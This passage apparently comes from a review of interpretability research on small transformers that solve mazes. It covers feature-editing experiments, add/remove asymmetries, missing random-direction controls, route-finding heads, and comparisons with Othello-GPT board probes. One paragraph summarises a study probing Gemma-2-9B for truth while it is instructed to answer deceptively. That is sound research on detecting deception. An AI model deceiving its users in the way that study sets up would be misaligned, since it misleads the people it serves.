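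The asymmetry matters for the claim that these features form a world model. Successful additions show that later layers respond to a feature when it is switched on, while successful removals would show that the path depends on the feature in unedited runs. Terry's weaker removals leave more doubt about that dependence, and for Stan there is no usable evidence on it.

Spies and colleagues also repeated the additions with a fixed strength of 10 for every feature, which mostly worked less well than using each feature's own maximum. They think this suggests that the later layers are sensitive to how strong a feature is. A strength of 10 is about twice the natural maximum of the (4,4) ↔ (4,5) feature in Terry (4.7) and somewhat below it in Stan (12.0). If other features are similar, the fixed strength was too high for Terry and too low for Stan.

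### Connections that Stan can use but not read

Stan's success rate of 35 per cent is low, but it is surprising that the additions worked at all, because Stan fails when the same extra connection is written into the text.

Editing a feature can add a connection without moving any tokens. Writing a ninth connection into the 3×3 list would move the origin, target and path four positions along, and in a maze at the limit of Stan's training range, that shift reaches the poorly trained position vectors. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's maze-solving generalises at least partly once it is decoupled from the positional encodings. This suggests that Stan's trouble with longer lists is mainly in reading them, and less in using an extra connection after reading it.

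The result is even more surprising because Stan represents each connection with two features. The edit switches on only the one specific to the connection, at semicolons that belong to other connections. The edit may work because feature 1422, the generic semicolon feature, is already active there. The edited semicolon would then have two specific features and one generic one active, a combination that no training input would have produced. This may partly explain why about two-thirds of the additions failed.

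Spies and colleagues describe the models as reasoning with more active features than they had in training. The size of the excess depends on whether one counts different connections or active features. In the 3×3 example, the edited maze has nine different connections instead of eight. But the edit switches on the added feature at all eight semicolons, so the number of active connection features doubles from 8 to 16. In a full 5×5 maze, it would go from 24 to 48. Each edit adds only one connection, so the results don't show how many extra connections Stan could handle.

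### Why adding may work better than removing

Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer may rely more on cues that a connection is present than on cues that it is absent. This fits the input, which lists open passages and never mentions walls. But it doesn't by itself explain why adding a feature works better than removing it. If the feature at the semicolon were the only cue for a connection, setting it to zero would delete that cue, and removal should work about as well as addition.

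Removing a passage can fail only if another cue for it survives the edit. If the later layers treat a passage as open when any one of several cues indicates it, then creating one cue is enough to add a passage, but removing a passage requires deleting all of them.

The cell tokens are the most likely source of a surviving cue, although nobody has tested this in Stan or Terry. The edit changes only the semicolons, so the two cells of the removed connection are still in the list, two tokens apart, and heads in later layers could collect them again. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found late attention to cell tokens in another maze model, hallway, where a head in the last layer attended mostly to tokens of cells one step along the maze from the current cell.

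Language models show the same kind of redundancy. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's default assistant character from the characters it plays on request. In a preliminary check, deleting a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They attribute this to several features sharing the same information and to the model reading that information at more than one token, so that it recomputes from one position what an edit deletes at another. They instead pushed activations along each feature's direction, because redundancy doesn't stop an added signal from taking effect.

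An autoencoder can also produce this kind of asymmetry without any redundancy in the network. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained small networks that stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. If the autoencoder learns a direction that points towards feature A, then when B is present the value before the $\max(0, \cdot)$ step is negative, so the learned feature's strength is zero and deleting it changes nothing. But pushing the activation backwards along the same direction still adds B. Bal found five such pairs, in which deletion had exactly no effect and steering worked well. This can't be what happens in Terry, whose connection features are strongly active when their connections are present.

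The difference in size between the two edits may matter more. In a full 5×5 maze, an addition puts the feature at 24 semicolons, while a removal deletes it at only one. A connection listed in the text also has its feature at only one semicolon, so if a later head spread its attention evenly over the semicolons, an added connection would reach the path tokens 24 times as strongly as a listed one. One could test this explanation by adding the feature at only one semicolon, or at lower strength, and measuring how much of the asymmetry remains.

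The correct answers also differ in difficulty. Adding a passage changes the answer by shortening the path, while removing one lengthens it, and a longer path usually passes more forks where the model can make a mistake. Removal inputs also contain a loop and an unusually long list. Scoring only the mazes that Terry solved before the edit reduces this problem, but a model may be easier to disrupt on inputs that it can barely solve.

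The asymmetry can even reverse depending on how success is defined. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to replace one answer of a language model with another by suppressing the features behind the first and amplifying those behind the second. Removing the old answer was easier than producing the new one. In all four subject areas, the most common outcome, seen in 36 to 66 per cent of the pairs, was that the old answer disappeared but the new one did not appear. Suppressing a random set of features of the same size removed the old answer nearly as often, because many kinds of damage to the model can do that.

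In the maze experiments, a removal presumably counts as successful only if the model avoids the deleted passage and writes the correct detour. Getting it to write the detour is closer to installing a new answer than to suppressing an old one. A looser criterion that accepted any path avoiding the deleted passage would probably raise the success rate, but it would also include edits that merely disrupt the model.

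A better removal test would keep the list at its usual length. In the 3×3 maze, (0,0) ↔ (1,0) could replace the dead end (1,2) ↔ (2,2) in the list. The list would still have eight connections, with every token at a familiar position, so the test would work even on Stan. Setting the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) to zero should then produce the old six-step path.

If removals still failed on such mazes, the next step would be to overwrite the vectors at the two cell tokens as well. Another variation is to replace the deleted feature with one for a different connection, so that the semicolon still encodes a connection. Beckmann and colleagues made a similar swap in their taxi model, subtracting the feature for one position and adding the feature for another.

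### The missing control

Spies and colleagues don't report any edits with random directions or unrelated features. Their comparison with the unedited reconstruction rules out autoencoder error as the cause of the changed path, but it doesn't show how often another edit of the same size would have produced the path they counted as a success.

Accidental success is probably a small worry for most mazes, because a disturbed model is unlikely to write exactly the path that a particular new passage makes possible. But it could happen in the 3×3 example, where a model that ignored the walls and headed straight for the target would write (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), the correct path after the edit. Jirpy often reached its target through walls without any editing. If a large edit of any kind made Stan or Terry do the same, some additions would succeed by accident. This would not help removals, because the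 correct path after a removal is the detour, so accidental successes would also contribute to the asymmetry.

Danilov and colleagues tested arbitrary edits by pushing the activations at each of three layers of Gemma along 50 random directions, at strengths drawn from those of real features. Between 40 and 72 per cent of the directions had effects consistent enough to pass the test used for real features. But most of these effects were hard to characterize, and none of the random directions brought out the assistant, as some real features did. Seeing some effect after a large edit is therefore weak evidence of what a feature represents. A specific predicted effect is much stronger evidence, and most of the maze edits provide it.

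*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a control that would suit the maze models. Its experiments add and delete features for letters in a language model, and compare each edit with two others of the same length, one along a random direction and one along the feature for an unrelated letter. In the 3×3 maze, the unrelated edit could switch on (2,1) ↔ (2,2), which should not change the path. If the model took the shortcut through (1,0) anyway, the original edit would be working by disturbing the model and not by adding a passage.

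In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They started from a probe that reads truth from the model's activations, then ranked autoencoder features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with about 6 per cent for the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe, and about 1 per cent for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

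A reader can't tell from the first kind of figure alone, such as Stan's 35 per cent, whether the chosen features were special.

### Why the edits were needed

The decision trees chose the connection features for how well they predicted which connections were present, not for any effect on the path. Several papers from 2026 find that this kind of evidence poorly predicts the effect of an edit.

The true features in Bal's small networks were known, so every match between a true feature and a learned one could be checked. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 well-matched features were causally inert, meaning that the learned feature was never active when the true one was present. In a badly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 were inert. The maze features pass this check, since they are active at the right semicolons, but that doesn't guarantee that later layers use them.

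Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, report that Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature ranked first by a standard kind of importance score barely changed this probability, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Over many such deletions in four models, predictions from linear probes got the sign of the effect right in only 17 to 35 per cent of the cases in which there was an effect. Predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each activation, got it right in 91 to 97 per cent.

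Part of the gap came from features active only at positions the probe didn't read, so the probe predicted that editing them would have no effect. Probes at a maze model's path marker likewise predict no effect from edits at the semicolons.

Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no statistic computed from ordinary inputs can determine the effect of an edit that goes beyond the variation in those inputs, because the inputs reveal only how the network responds to that variation. For example, suppose each semicolon always contains exactly one connection vector. Comparing two inputs at the same semicolon then shows the effect of replacing $d_B$ with $d_A$, a change of $d_A - d_B$. If the connection vectors are linearly independent, no combination of such changes equals $d_A$ alone. But adding a connection adds $d_A$ alone, and removing one subtracts it.

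No matter how accurately the trees predicted connections, they couldn't have shown that switching on a second connection at a semicolon would open a passage. The causal claim depends on the new evidence from the successful additions.

### A changed route or a changed step?

Adding features does not show how much of the model's route-finding they influence. Some successful additions could be explained by a simple local rule that makes (1,0) more probable as the next cell when the feature for (0,0) ↔ (1,0) is active and the path has reached (0,0). A model with this rule would respond to the feature without using a map to plan.

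The two possibilities give different paths when the route has to change before it reaches the new passage. Suppose the 3×3 maze has its origin at (1,1) and its target at (0,0). The only path runs (1,1), (1,2), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), and the other way, through (1,0), leads to a dead end. Adding (0,0) ↔ (1,0) makes (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) the shortest path. The first step now has to go to (1,0) instead of (1,2), even though the passage between (1,1) and (1,0) was already open. The local rule doesn't apply at (1,1), so a model that relied on it would still step to (1,2).

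Spies and colleagues pooled their results and didn't report such mazes separately. Sorting the existing examples by whether the first changed step crosses the added passage would show whether the edits change only the next step or also the choices that lead up to it.

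## How the model may turn connections into a route

Nobody has traced the full computation from connections to path in hallway, jirpy, Stan or Terry. At each cell, a model has to find the neighbours with open passages, leave out the one it just came from and, at a fork, pick the branch that contains the target. Researchers have found attention heads in hallway that may help find the neighbours and the target, but they have found nothing in any of the four models that picks the branch. The best evidence on how a network might pick it comes from other networks trained on similar tasks.

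### Scoring each head's contribution

Ivanitskiy and colleagues searched for the heads behind hallway's path-following with a method called direct logit attribution. A logit is a token's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Every head adds to the sum from which the network computes these scores, so researchers can calculate how much of a token's score came straight from one head. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the measure is

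$$C_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,c) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{LayerNorm}\big(R_{l,h}(p)\big) \cdot \big(E(c) - r(c)\big), \qquad r(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}| - 1} \sum_{t \neq c} E(t)$$

Each case in the set $\mathcal{D}$ is a prompt $p$ and its correct next token $c$. $R_{l,h}(p)$ is the vector the head writes, and LayerNorm rescales it to match the scaling inside the network. $E(c)$ is the correct token's embedding, and $r(c)$ is the average embedding of all the other tokens in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The embedding is used here in place of the vector the network uses to score the token, and the two can differ.

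Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the first token is correct. The average of the other two is (−0.5, 0.5), so $E(c) - r(c)$ is (1.5, −0.5). A head that writes (0.8, 0.2) gets a value of 1.1. A head that writes (0.2, 0.8) gets −0.1, because it mostly supports the second token.

The measure compares the correct token with the average of all the others, so at a fork it barely distinguishes a head that raises only the correct branch's score from one that raises both branches' scores equally. With a vocabulary of 60 tokens, a head that raises both scores by 1 gets 1 − 1/59, or about 0.98, while a head that raises only the correct one by 1 gets 1. The measure also leaves out a head's effects through later layers, so a head that finds the target and passes that information to those layers could be essential and still get a value near zero.

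### Three heads in hallway

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the measure to pick out heads and examined where they attend. L5H0, a head in hallway's last layer, attends to recent mentions of the current cell, mainly the mention between the two target markers. The current cell appears there only when the path has reached the target, so the head may help hallway detect that the path is complete. It contributes nothing to predicting the first cell of the path, presumably because the current token is then a marker rather than a cell.

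L1H2 attends to the marker that closes the target, whichever part of the path the model is predicting. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later head then attends to the token just before this marker, which is the target, and that the model uses the target to choose a branch at forks and to decide when to stop. A simpler possibility is that a layer-0 head copies the target onto the closing marker, as Stan's heads copy cells onto semicolons, so that L1H2 can collect the target directly.

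Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the third head, L5H3, an adjacency head. They measured its attention on 200 examples, each with the model partway along a path, and plotted it against the distance between the current cell and the attended cell. The distance was overwhelmingly one step, counted along open passages. The embeddings alone can't explain this, because they contain no information about walls.

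A small share of the attention went to cells three, five or more steps away. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that two cells side by side on the lattice are always an odd number of steps apart, even with a wall between them. In the 3×3 example, (0,0) and (1,0) are neighbours on the lattice but five steps apart through the maze. The head therefore sometimes attends through walls, and this could contribute to illegal steps.

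In a maze without forks, an adjacency head is almost enough to follow the corridor, because after the first step only one open neighbour is not yet on the path. At a fork, the head only narrows the choice. At (1,2) in the 3×3 example, excluding the cell the path came from still leaves two options, the correct branch and a dead end.

The distance plot has another weakness. The previous cell of the path is also one step away, so a head that simply attended one token back would produce much the same plot without any information about the maze. Measuring attention to the previous and next cells separately would show how much of it depends on the connections.

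It is also unclear how the head finds the neighbours. Each token in this kind of transformer can only receive information from earlier tokens, so in (1,2) ↔ (0,2) the token for (0,2) can hold information about (1,2), but not the reverse. When the path reaches (1,2), the head could find (0,2) by attending to tokens that hold information about (1,2). When the path reaches (0,2), the same method would miss (1,2) in this connection. The model would have to use the semicolon, or the mention of (0,2) itself, which is the kind of token that L5H0 attends to. Ivanitskiy and colleagues plotted attention by cell and not by mention, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities.

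All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers left deleting the heads to future work, and their workshop paper calls the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary. The heads also come from hallway, the model in which linear probes found no clear map of the maze, so they may look up connections in the list without using a map.

### Legal steps in jirpy

For jirpy, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the Tuned Lens, a method for estimating what a network would predict if it stopped after a given layer. For each layer, researchers train a linear "translator" $L_l$ that turns the residual stream at that layer into an estimate of its final state:

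$$L_l\big(R_l(t)\big) \approx R_{\text{final}}(t)$$

They then convert the estimate into token probabilities in the usual way. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did this for the cells in the paths of 50 rollouts. For each cell, they added up the probability on neighbours connected to it by an open passage and, separately, on all its lattice neighbours. In the 3×3 example, the lattice neighbours of (0,1) are (0,0), (0,2) and (1,1), but only the first two are connected to it.

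After the first layer, the residual stream contained considerable information about whether the next token would be a cell. From layer 2 onwards, connected neighbours became relatively more probable, and the later layers gradually refined this. The largest changes occurred in the same layers where probes read the maze most clearly from the path marker.

The match in timing is suggestive, but the two measurements come from different places in the text, with the probes reading the marker and the lens reading the path. A translator, like a probe, may also rely on information that merely correlates with the final answer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that heads like hallway's adjacency head may explain the later refinement, but they identified that head only in hallway. The result also concerns only whether steps are legal, so a model could put all its probability on connected neighbours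 and still take the wrong branch at every fork.

### Two places where the maze is stored

Researchers have found the maze represented in two places, in different models. In Stan and Terry, it is spread over the semicolons after layer 0, with one connection at each. In jirpy, probes can decode all of it from the single marker that opens the path, most accurately at layer 2. No published experiment has found both representations in the same model, but they could be two stages of one process, in which layer 0 assembles the connections and the next layers gather them at the marker.

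Only edits to the semicolons have changed the path as intended. Spies and colleagues made these edits before layer 1, so the results don't show whether the path tokens read the semicolons, the marker or both. If later heads use the semicolons to build a map at the marker, the edits change that map too, and the path would change in the same way in all three cases.

Two experiments could separate these possibilities. One is to run a model on maze A but replace the vector at the path marker, after layer 2, with the vector from maze B. If the model then follows maze B, it relies on the map at the marker. The other is to block the path tokens from attending to the adjacency list from layer 3 onwards. If the paths are still correct, the model no longer needs the list.

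### Working backwards from the target

Brinkmann and colleagues give the most complete account of how a transformer finds a path. Their model has six layers with one attention head each and about 1.2 million parameters, which makes it similar in size to the hallway model. It reads the shuffled edges of a tree with 16 nodes, then a goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

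The first layer gathers each edge at one token and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, a head attends to the edge that leads into the most recently copied node and copies the node at its other end. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. Each one climbs the tree by one level, so the five layers after the first can climb five levels.

They tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a head's job is to write the node three levels above the goal, for example, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They scored the result as

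$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error of uniform guessing. If guessing had an error of 3, the intact model 0.1 and the scrubbed model 0.2, the score would be 97 per cent. For paths of up to five steps, the real score was close to 100 per cent, which is far stronger evidence than an attention pattern provides.

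For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens it no longer uses for anything else, and joins them at the last position. Replacing these stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a large effect on those longer than five.

When both methods fall short, the model raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. A rule like this would solve the 3×3 maze without any search, because the wrong branches at (1,2) and (1,1) are each a single-cell dead end, but it would fail in mazes with longer dead ends.

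Mazes without loops are also trees, so Stan or Terry could plausibly use a similar method, storing pieces of path at the semicolon tokens. But the tree task is easier in one important respect. Each node has only one parent, and the input uses different tokens for parent and child, so each step up the tree leads to exactly one node. Maze connections have no direction, so a head working back from (2,0) in the example would go to (1,0), then (1,1), and would then find both the dead end (2,1) and the correct cell (1,2).

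A maze model would therefore need to keep a growing set of cells and some record of how far each is from the target. At (1,2), the correct branch starts two steps from the target and the wrong one starts four steps away, so a search outwards from the target would reach the correct branch first. But at one step per layer, the five layers after layer 0 in Stan and Terry would cover only five steps, while a path in a full 5×5 maze can have 24.

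*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a faster method in transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles. For every node at once, the model stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer joins these sets, so if A leads to B and B leads to C, the model adds C to the set for A. The distance covered can double with each layer, so three layers are enough for eight steps.

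This wouldn't work unchanged in a maze, because every cell can be reached from every other. The model would have to store which neighbour leads to which cells, or how far away they are. Also, every token in their models can attend to every other, whereas a semicolon in the maze models can combine its connection only with those listed before it.

*Spectral Journey* (2025), a study of shortest-path prediction, describes a method that relies on distances between edge embeddings. A maze model might similarly compare each open neighbour with the target and choose the closest, but only if its internal distances reflected the walls. Hallway's cell embeddings encode only the lattice, so the distances between them don't reflect the walls.

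### Heading for the target without planning

A network may also reach a target without working out the route. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers on in-context reinforcement learning. The model reads a record of exploratory moves in a new environment, including any rewards found, and must pick the best action from a given state with its weights fixed.

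In an open 5×5 grid, the model arranged the cells according to their real positions, calculated the angle from the current cell to the goal and moved in that direction. Fang and Rajan could decode this angle accurately by layer 2. They also blocked the token for the current state from attending to the moves between that state and the goal, which the model would need to plan a path at the moment of decision, and it still chose correctly.

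The grid had no inner walls, so the direction of the goal was enough to choose a move. In a maze it often isn't, as at the two forks of the 3×3 example. Jirpy sometimes walks into walls, as a model that relied on direction would tend to do, but a model using a different method could make the same mistake. Direction could still be part of the method. Beckmann and colleagues found that their taxi model combines a map with a separate signal for the goal's direction, and that deleting this signal left its moves legal but made distant goals hard to reach.

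Fang and Rajan's other task is closer to the maze models. It used a branching maze of 127 states with a reward at the end of one branch. In all but six states, the best action is to go back towards the root. Those six lie on the route from the root to the reward. The model marked the recorded moves that belonged to this route, apparently joining them up backwards from the reward. To choose an action, the last layer needed only the moves that involved the current state, so the model had already found the route while processing its record of past moves.

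The order of the maze text limits how far Stan or Terry could do the same. The target comes after the whole adjacency list, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so no semicolon can encode whether its connection lies on the route. Before the path begins, the model can combine the map with the target only at the target cell and the two markers that follow it. The semicolons could still hold pieces of route that don't depend on the target, like those in the tree model. Fang and Rajan's blocking experiment would be a useful test. If a model still chose correctly at a fork after losing access to the connections between the fork and the target, it must have worked out the choice earlier.

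### Editing the target instead of the walls

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of maze solver, a convolutional network, which processes images through grids of numbers called channels. It learned by trial and error to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right 5×5 corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and headed for that corner.

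Researchers found 11 channels out of 128 about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move changed at 40 per cent of the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the preferred move changed at only 11 per cent of these squares.

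Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, but this gave only partial control. On 13×13 mazes, the average probability of each step directly towards the chosen square was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

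These edits changed the convolutional network's target and kept the passages, whereas Spies and colleagues changed the passages in Stan and Terry and kept the target. The results suggest that a network can store its target separately enough that changing it redirects the rest of the computation, but Mini and colleagues didn't trace how the network gets from the target to a route. It may not be doing a clean search, because the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the network would go there, even after they accounted for the number of steps.

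The convolutional network is only loosely comparable to text-trained models. It receives the maze as an image, so it doesn't have to learn which cells are neighbours. It also chooses one move at a time in an environment that stops it at walls, while jirpy can write an illegal step and continue.

The poster on hallway and jirpy lists redirecting a maze transformer to a new target as an open question. A first attempt in Stan or Terry could replace the vectors at the target cell and its closing marker with those from a prompt with the same maze but a different target. If the model then wrote a legal path to the new target, the vectors at those two tokens would be enough to determine where the path goes. Repeating the swap after each layer would show by which layer the later tokens have received the information about the target, and so narrow down the layers where the model chooses its branches.

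## Comparison with transformers trained on Othello

Researchers decoded a game board from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, before anyone decoded a maze from jirpy. They also changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Those edits worked far more often than the maze edits. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks and the editing methods, but some doubts about Othello-GPT's decoded board also apply to the decoded mazes.

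In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vectors have 512 numbers, like Stan's and Terry's. Each of the 60 squares outside the centre has its own token, and the input lists the squares in order of play, without colours or the state of the board.

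The trained model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left every game that opens at C5, a quarter of the game tree, out of the training data.

To predict legal moves, the network has to work out disc colours that are not in the input. Suppose black opens at C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5, so it turns black. If white replies at C6, the disc on D5 lies between C6 and the white disc on E4, and it turns white again. If white replies at C4, it stays black. D5 is a central square, so the vocabulary has no token for it.

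### Probing for the wrong colours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time. At every layer, linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of tiles, only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with a second, nonlinear layer were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent of tiles, compared with more than 25 per cent on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

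*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) attributed the low accuracy of linear probes to the use of black and white labels. When each disc was instead labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes were right on 99.6 per cent of tiles, up from 75.0 per cent.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when

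$$m = c\,t = 1$$

and so the colour is $c = m\,t$. Suppose the activation contains $m$ and $t$ as two separate numbers. To recover the colour, a linear probe would need a score $am + bt + k$ that is positive when $m$ and $t$ agree and negative when they differ. But the scores for the two cases of agreement add up to $2k$, and so do the scores for the two cases of disagreement, so they can't have opposite signs. A linear probe can find out which tiles are occupied, but it has to guess their colour. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

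The relative labels suit the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. They also fit the network's attention, since Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. A head can do this by attending to every second token, as long as nobody has to pass. The input doesn't mark passes. *How High Is 0.6?*, a study of baselines for probing, found that the model's next move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions overall but in 98.67 per cent of those after a pass.

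*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also compared the probes' accuracy with that of predicting the board as if discs never changed colour, to see how much of it reflects the hard part of the task. The linear probe's accuracy of 0.99 covers 92 per cent of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, so the baseline is about seven tiles in eight if 0.99 is exact. By the same measure, an accuracy of 90 per cent for jirpy's wall probes covers only 71 per cent of the distance, because guessing already scores 65.3 per cent on full 6×6 mazes.

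The maze researchers may have made a similar mistake at first. Spies and colleagues suspect that earlier edits along single probe directions failed because Stan encodes a connection with two features. In Othello, the wrong labels made the linear probes inaccurate, but edits based on a nonlinear probe still worked. The linear probes in the maze models were accurate despite the failed edits. Inaccurate probes can therefore be a sign that researchers are probing for the wrong thing, but they can make this mistake even when their probes are accurate.

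### Editing the board

To change the colour of one tile in the model's internal board, Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the nonlinear probe classified the tile as the new colour. They then ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment, because each layer partly restored the old colour. Editing five layers in a row worked best.

They tested 1,000 positions in which the edit changed the set of legal moves. If the edited board allows eight legal moves, for example, the test takes the model's eight most probable moves and counts every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

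The compared lists have the same length, so each illegal move wrongly included leaves out a legal one. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors per edit means that at most 6 per cent of the edits produced any error. This is a success rate of at least 94 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for adding connections in Stan.

Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler edit. They added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activation at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is also good evidence for their labels, since adding a direction works only if later layers read the tile's state along a similar direction.

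Editing a single layer can work too. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, changed the decoded board at one layer, converted it back into an activation and compared the resulting move scores with those for a real game that reached the edited board. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the next move, although the probes there were 99.5 per cent accurate, as high as at any other layer.

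Hazineh and colleagues also trained a model with one layer and one attention head, which played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes decoded the board from it about as well as from the eight-layer model after the first layer. But editing the board in one-layer models didn't change the next move as intended, whereas a model with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the full-sized one. So the one-layer models seem not to use the board that probes can decode from them. The probes on jirpy don't rule this out for that model either.

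### Where the two sets of experiments differ

| | Othello-GPT | Maze models |
|---|---|---|
| World in the input | Not stated, must be computed from the moves | Stated as a list of connections |
| Where it is decoded | At the latest move, all tiles together | One connection at each semicolon (Stan, Terry), or all at the path marker (jirpy) |
| First code probed for | Black, white, empty | One direction per wall |
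| Code that allowed edits | Mine, yours, empty | One feature per connection, with a shared second feature in Stan |
| Layers edited | Five (Li and colleagues), all (Nanda and colleagues) or one (Hazineh and colleagues) | One |
| Changing or adding an item | 2.72 errors reduced to 0.10 | 35 per cent success in Stan |
| Removing an item | Adding an "empty" direction, 2.73 errors reduced to 0.02 | Setting a feature to zero, less successful than adding |
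| Correct output | Any legal move | One particular path |

The last row probably explains much of the difference in success rates. Once Othello-GPT has the right board, the legal moves follow from a fixed rule about short lines of discs. A maze model with the right connections still has to find the route, and a single wrong choice at a fork counts as a failed edit. Stan may have failed some edits because it did not solve the edited maze, even if its later layers represented the new passage correctly.

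The position of the edit also matters. Othello researchers edit activations only at the latest move, so attention in the next layer can bring back the old state from earlier moves. This explains why Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that the network still uses the output of earlier layers, or that it compensates for the edit.

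Spies and colleagues edited every semicolon, which leaves fewer places where the old information could remain. But they edited only after layer 0, so later layers could rebuild a deleted connection from its cell tokens. Repeating the removal after each layer might work better. This would require features for the later layers, and the team already has autoencoders for layers 2 to 4 of Terry.

### Erasing a disc and deleting a connection

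In Othello, Nanda and colleagues erased discs by adding the direction for "empty". The average error fell from 2.73 to 0.02, a better result than changing a disc's colour gave. Removals were weaker in Terry, but the two edits do different things, so the results don't conflict.

Every playable tile is empty at the start of a game, so empty tiles are common in the training data, and adding the "empty" direction puts a tile into a familiar state. By contrast, setting a connection's feature to zero at its own semicolon creates a semicolon that follows no connection, which never occurs in the training data. Researchers also know of no feature in Terry that marks the presence of a wall, so they have no equivalent feature to add.

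A tile is empty if nobody has played on it, and attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played moves to the latest position. Nanda and colleagues found that the vector these heads write for a move points nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty" on that tile, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Adding the "empty" direction therefore cancels what the heads wrote, and adding enough of it makes the component along the heads' vector negative. A comparable edit in Terry would subtract more of the connection's direction than the semicolon contains.

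Nanda and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to deleting a feature. Linear probes could read which tiles had just changed colour, so they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such tile and checked whether the model's predicted legal moves changed to match. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. By the pairing argument, up to a quarter of these edits may have produced errors, compared with at most 5 per cent of edits that changed a colour by addition.

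This resembles the asymmetry between adding and removing connections, and may have a similar explanation. The flip also affects the "mine" and "yours" directions for the same tile, so subtracting "flipped" leaves other evidence of the new colour. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test positions.

### Autoencoders on Othello-GPT

Sparse autoencoders find Othello features less neatly than they find connections in Terry. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and feed-forward layer of a small Othello model. The model has six layers, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters, so it is about the same size as hallway. Features in the early layers respond to the latest move, those in the middle layers to a player's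 own discs or the opponent's, and those in the last layer to empty tiles and legal moves.

He and colleagues then traced how the model recognised a flipped disc in one game. Three features in the first attention layer each retrieved one of three consecutive moves that lay in a line on the board. The feed-forward network in the next layer worked like an AND gate, becoming active for the flip when all three were present. A maze model needs a similar operation on two cells to keep the connections distinct when a later head adds them up. The Othello case shows that a network of this size can learn such an operation, but He and colleagues studied individual inputs and don't claim that the whole model works this way.

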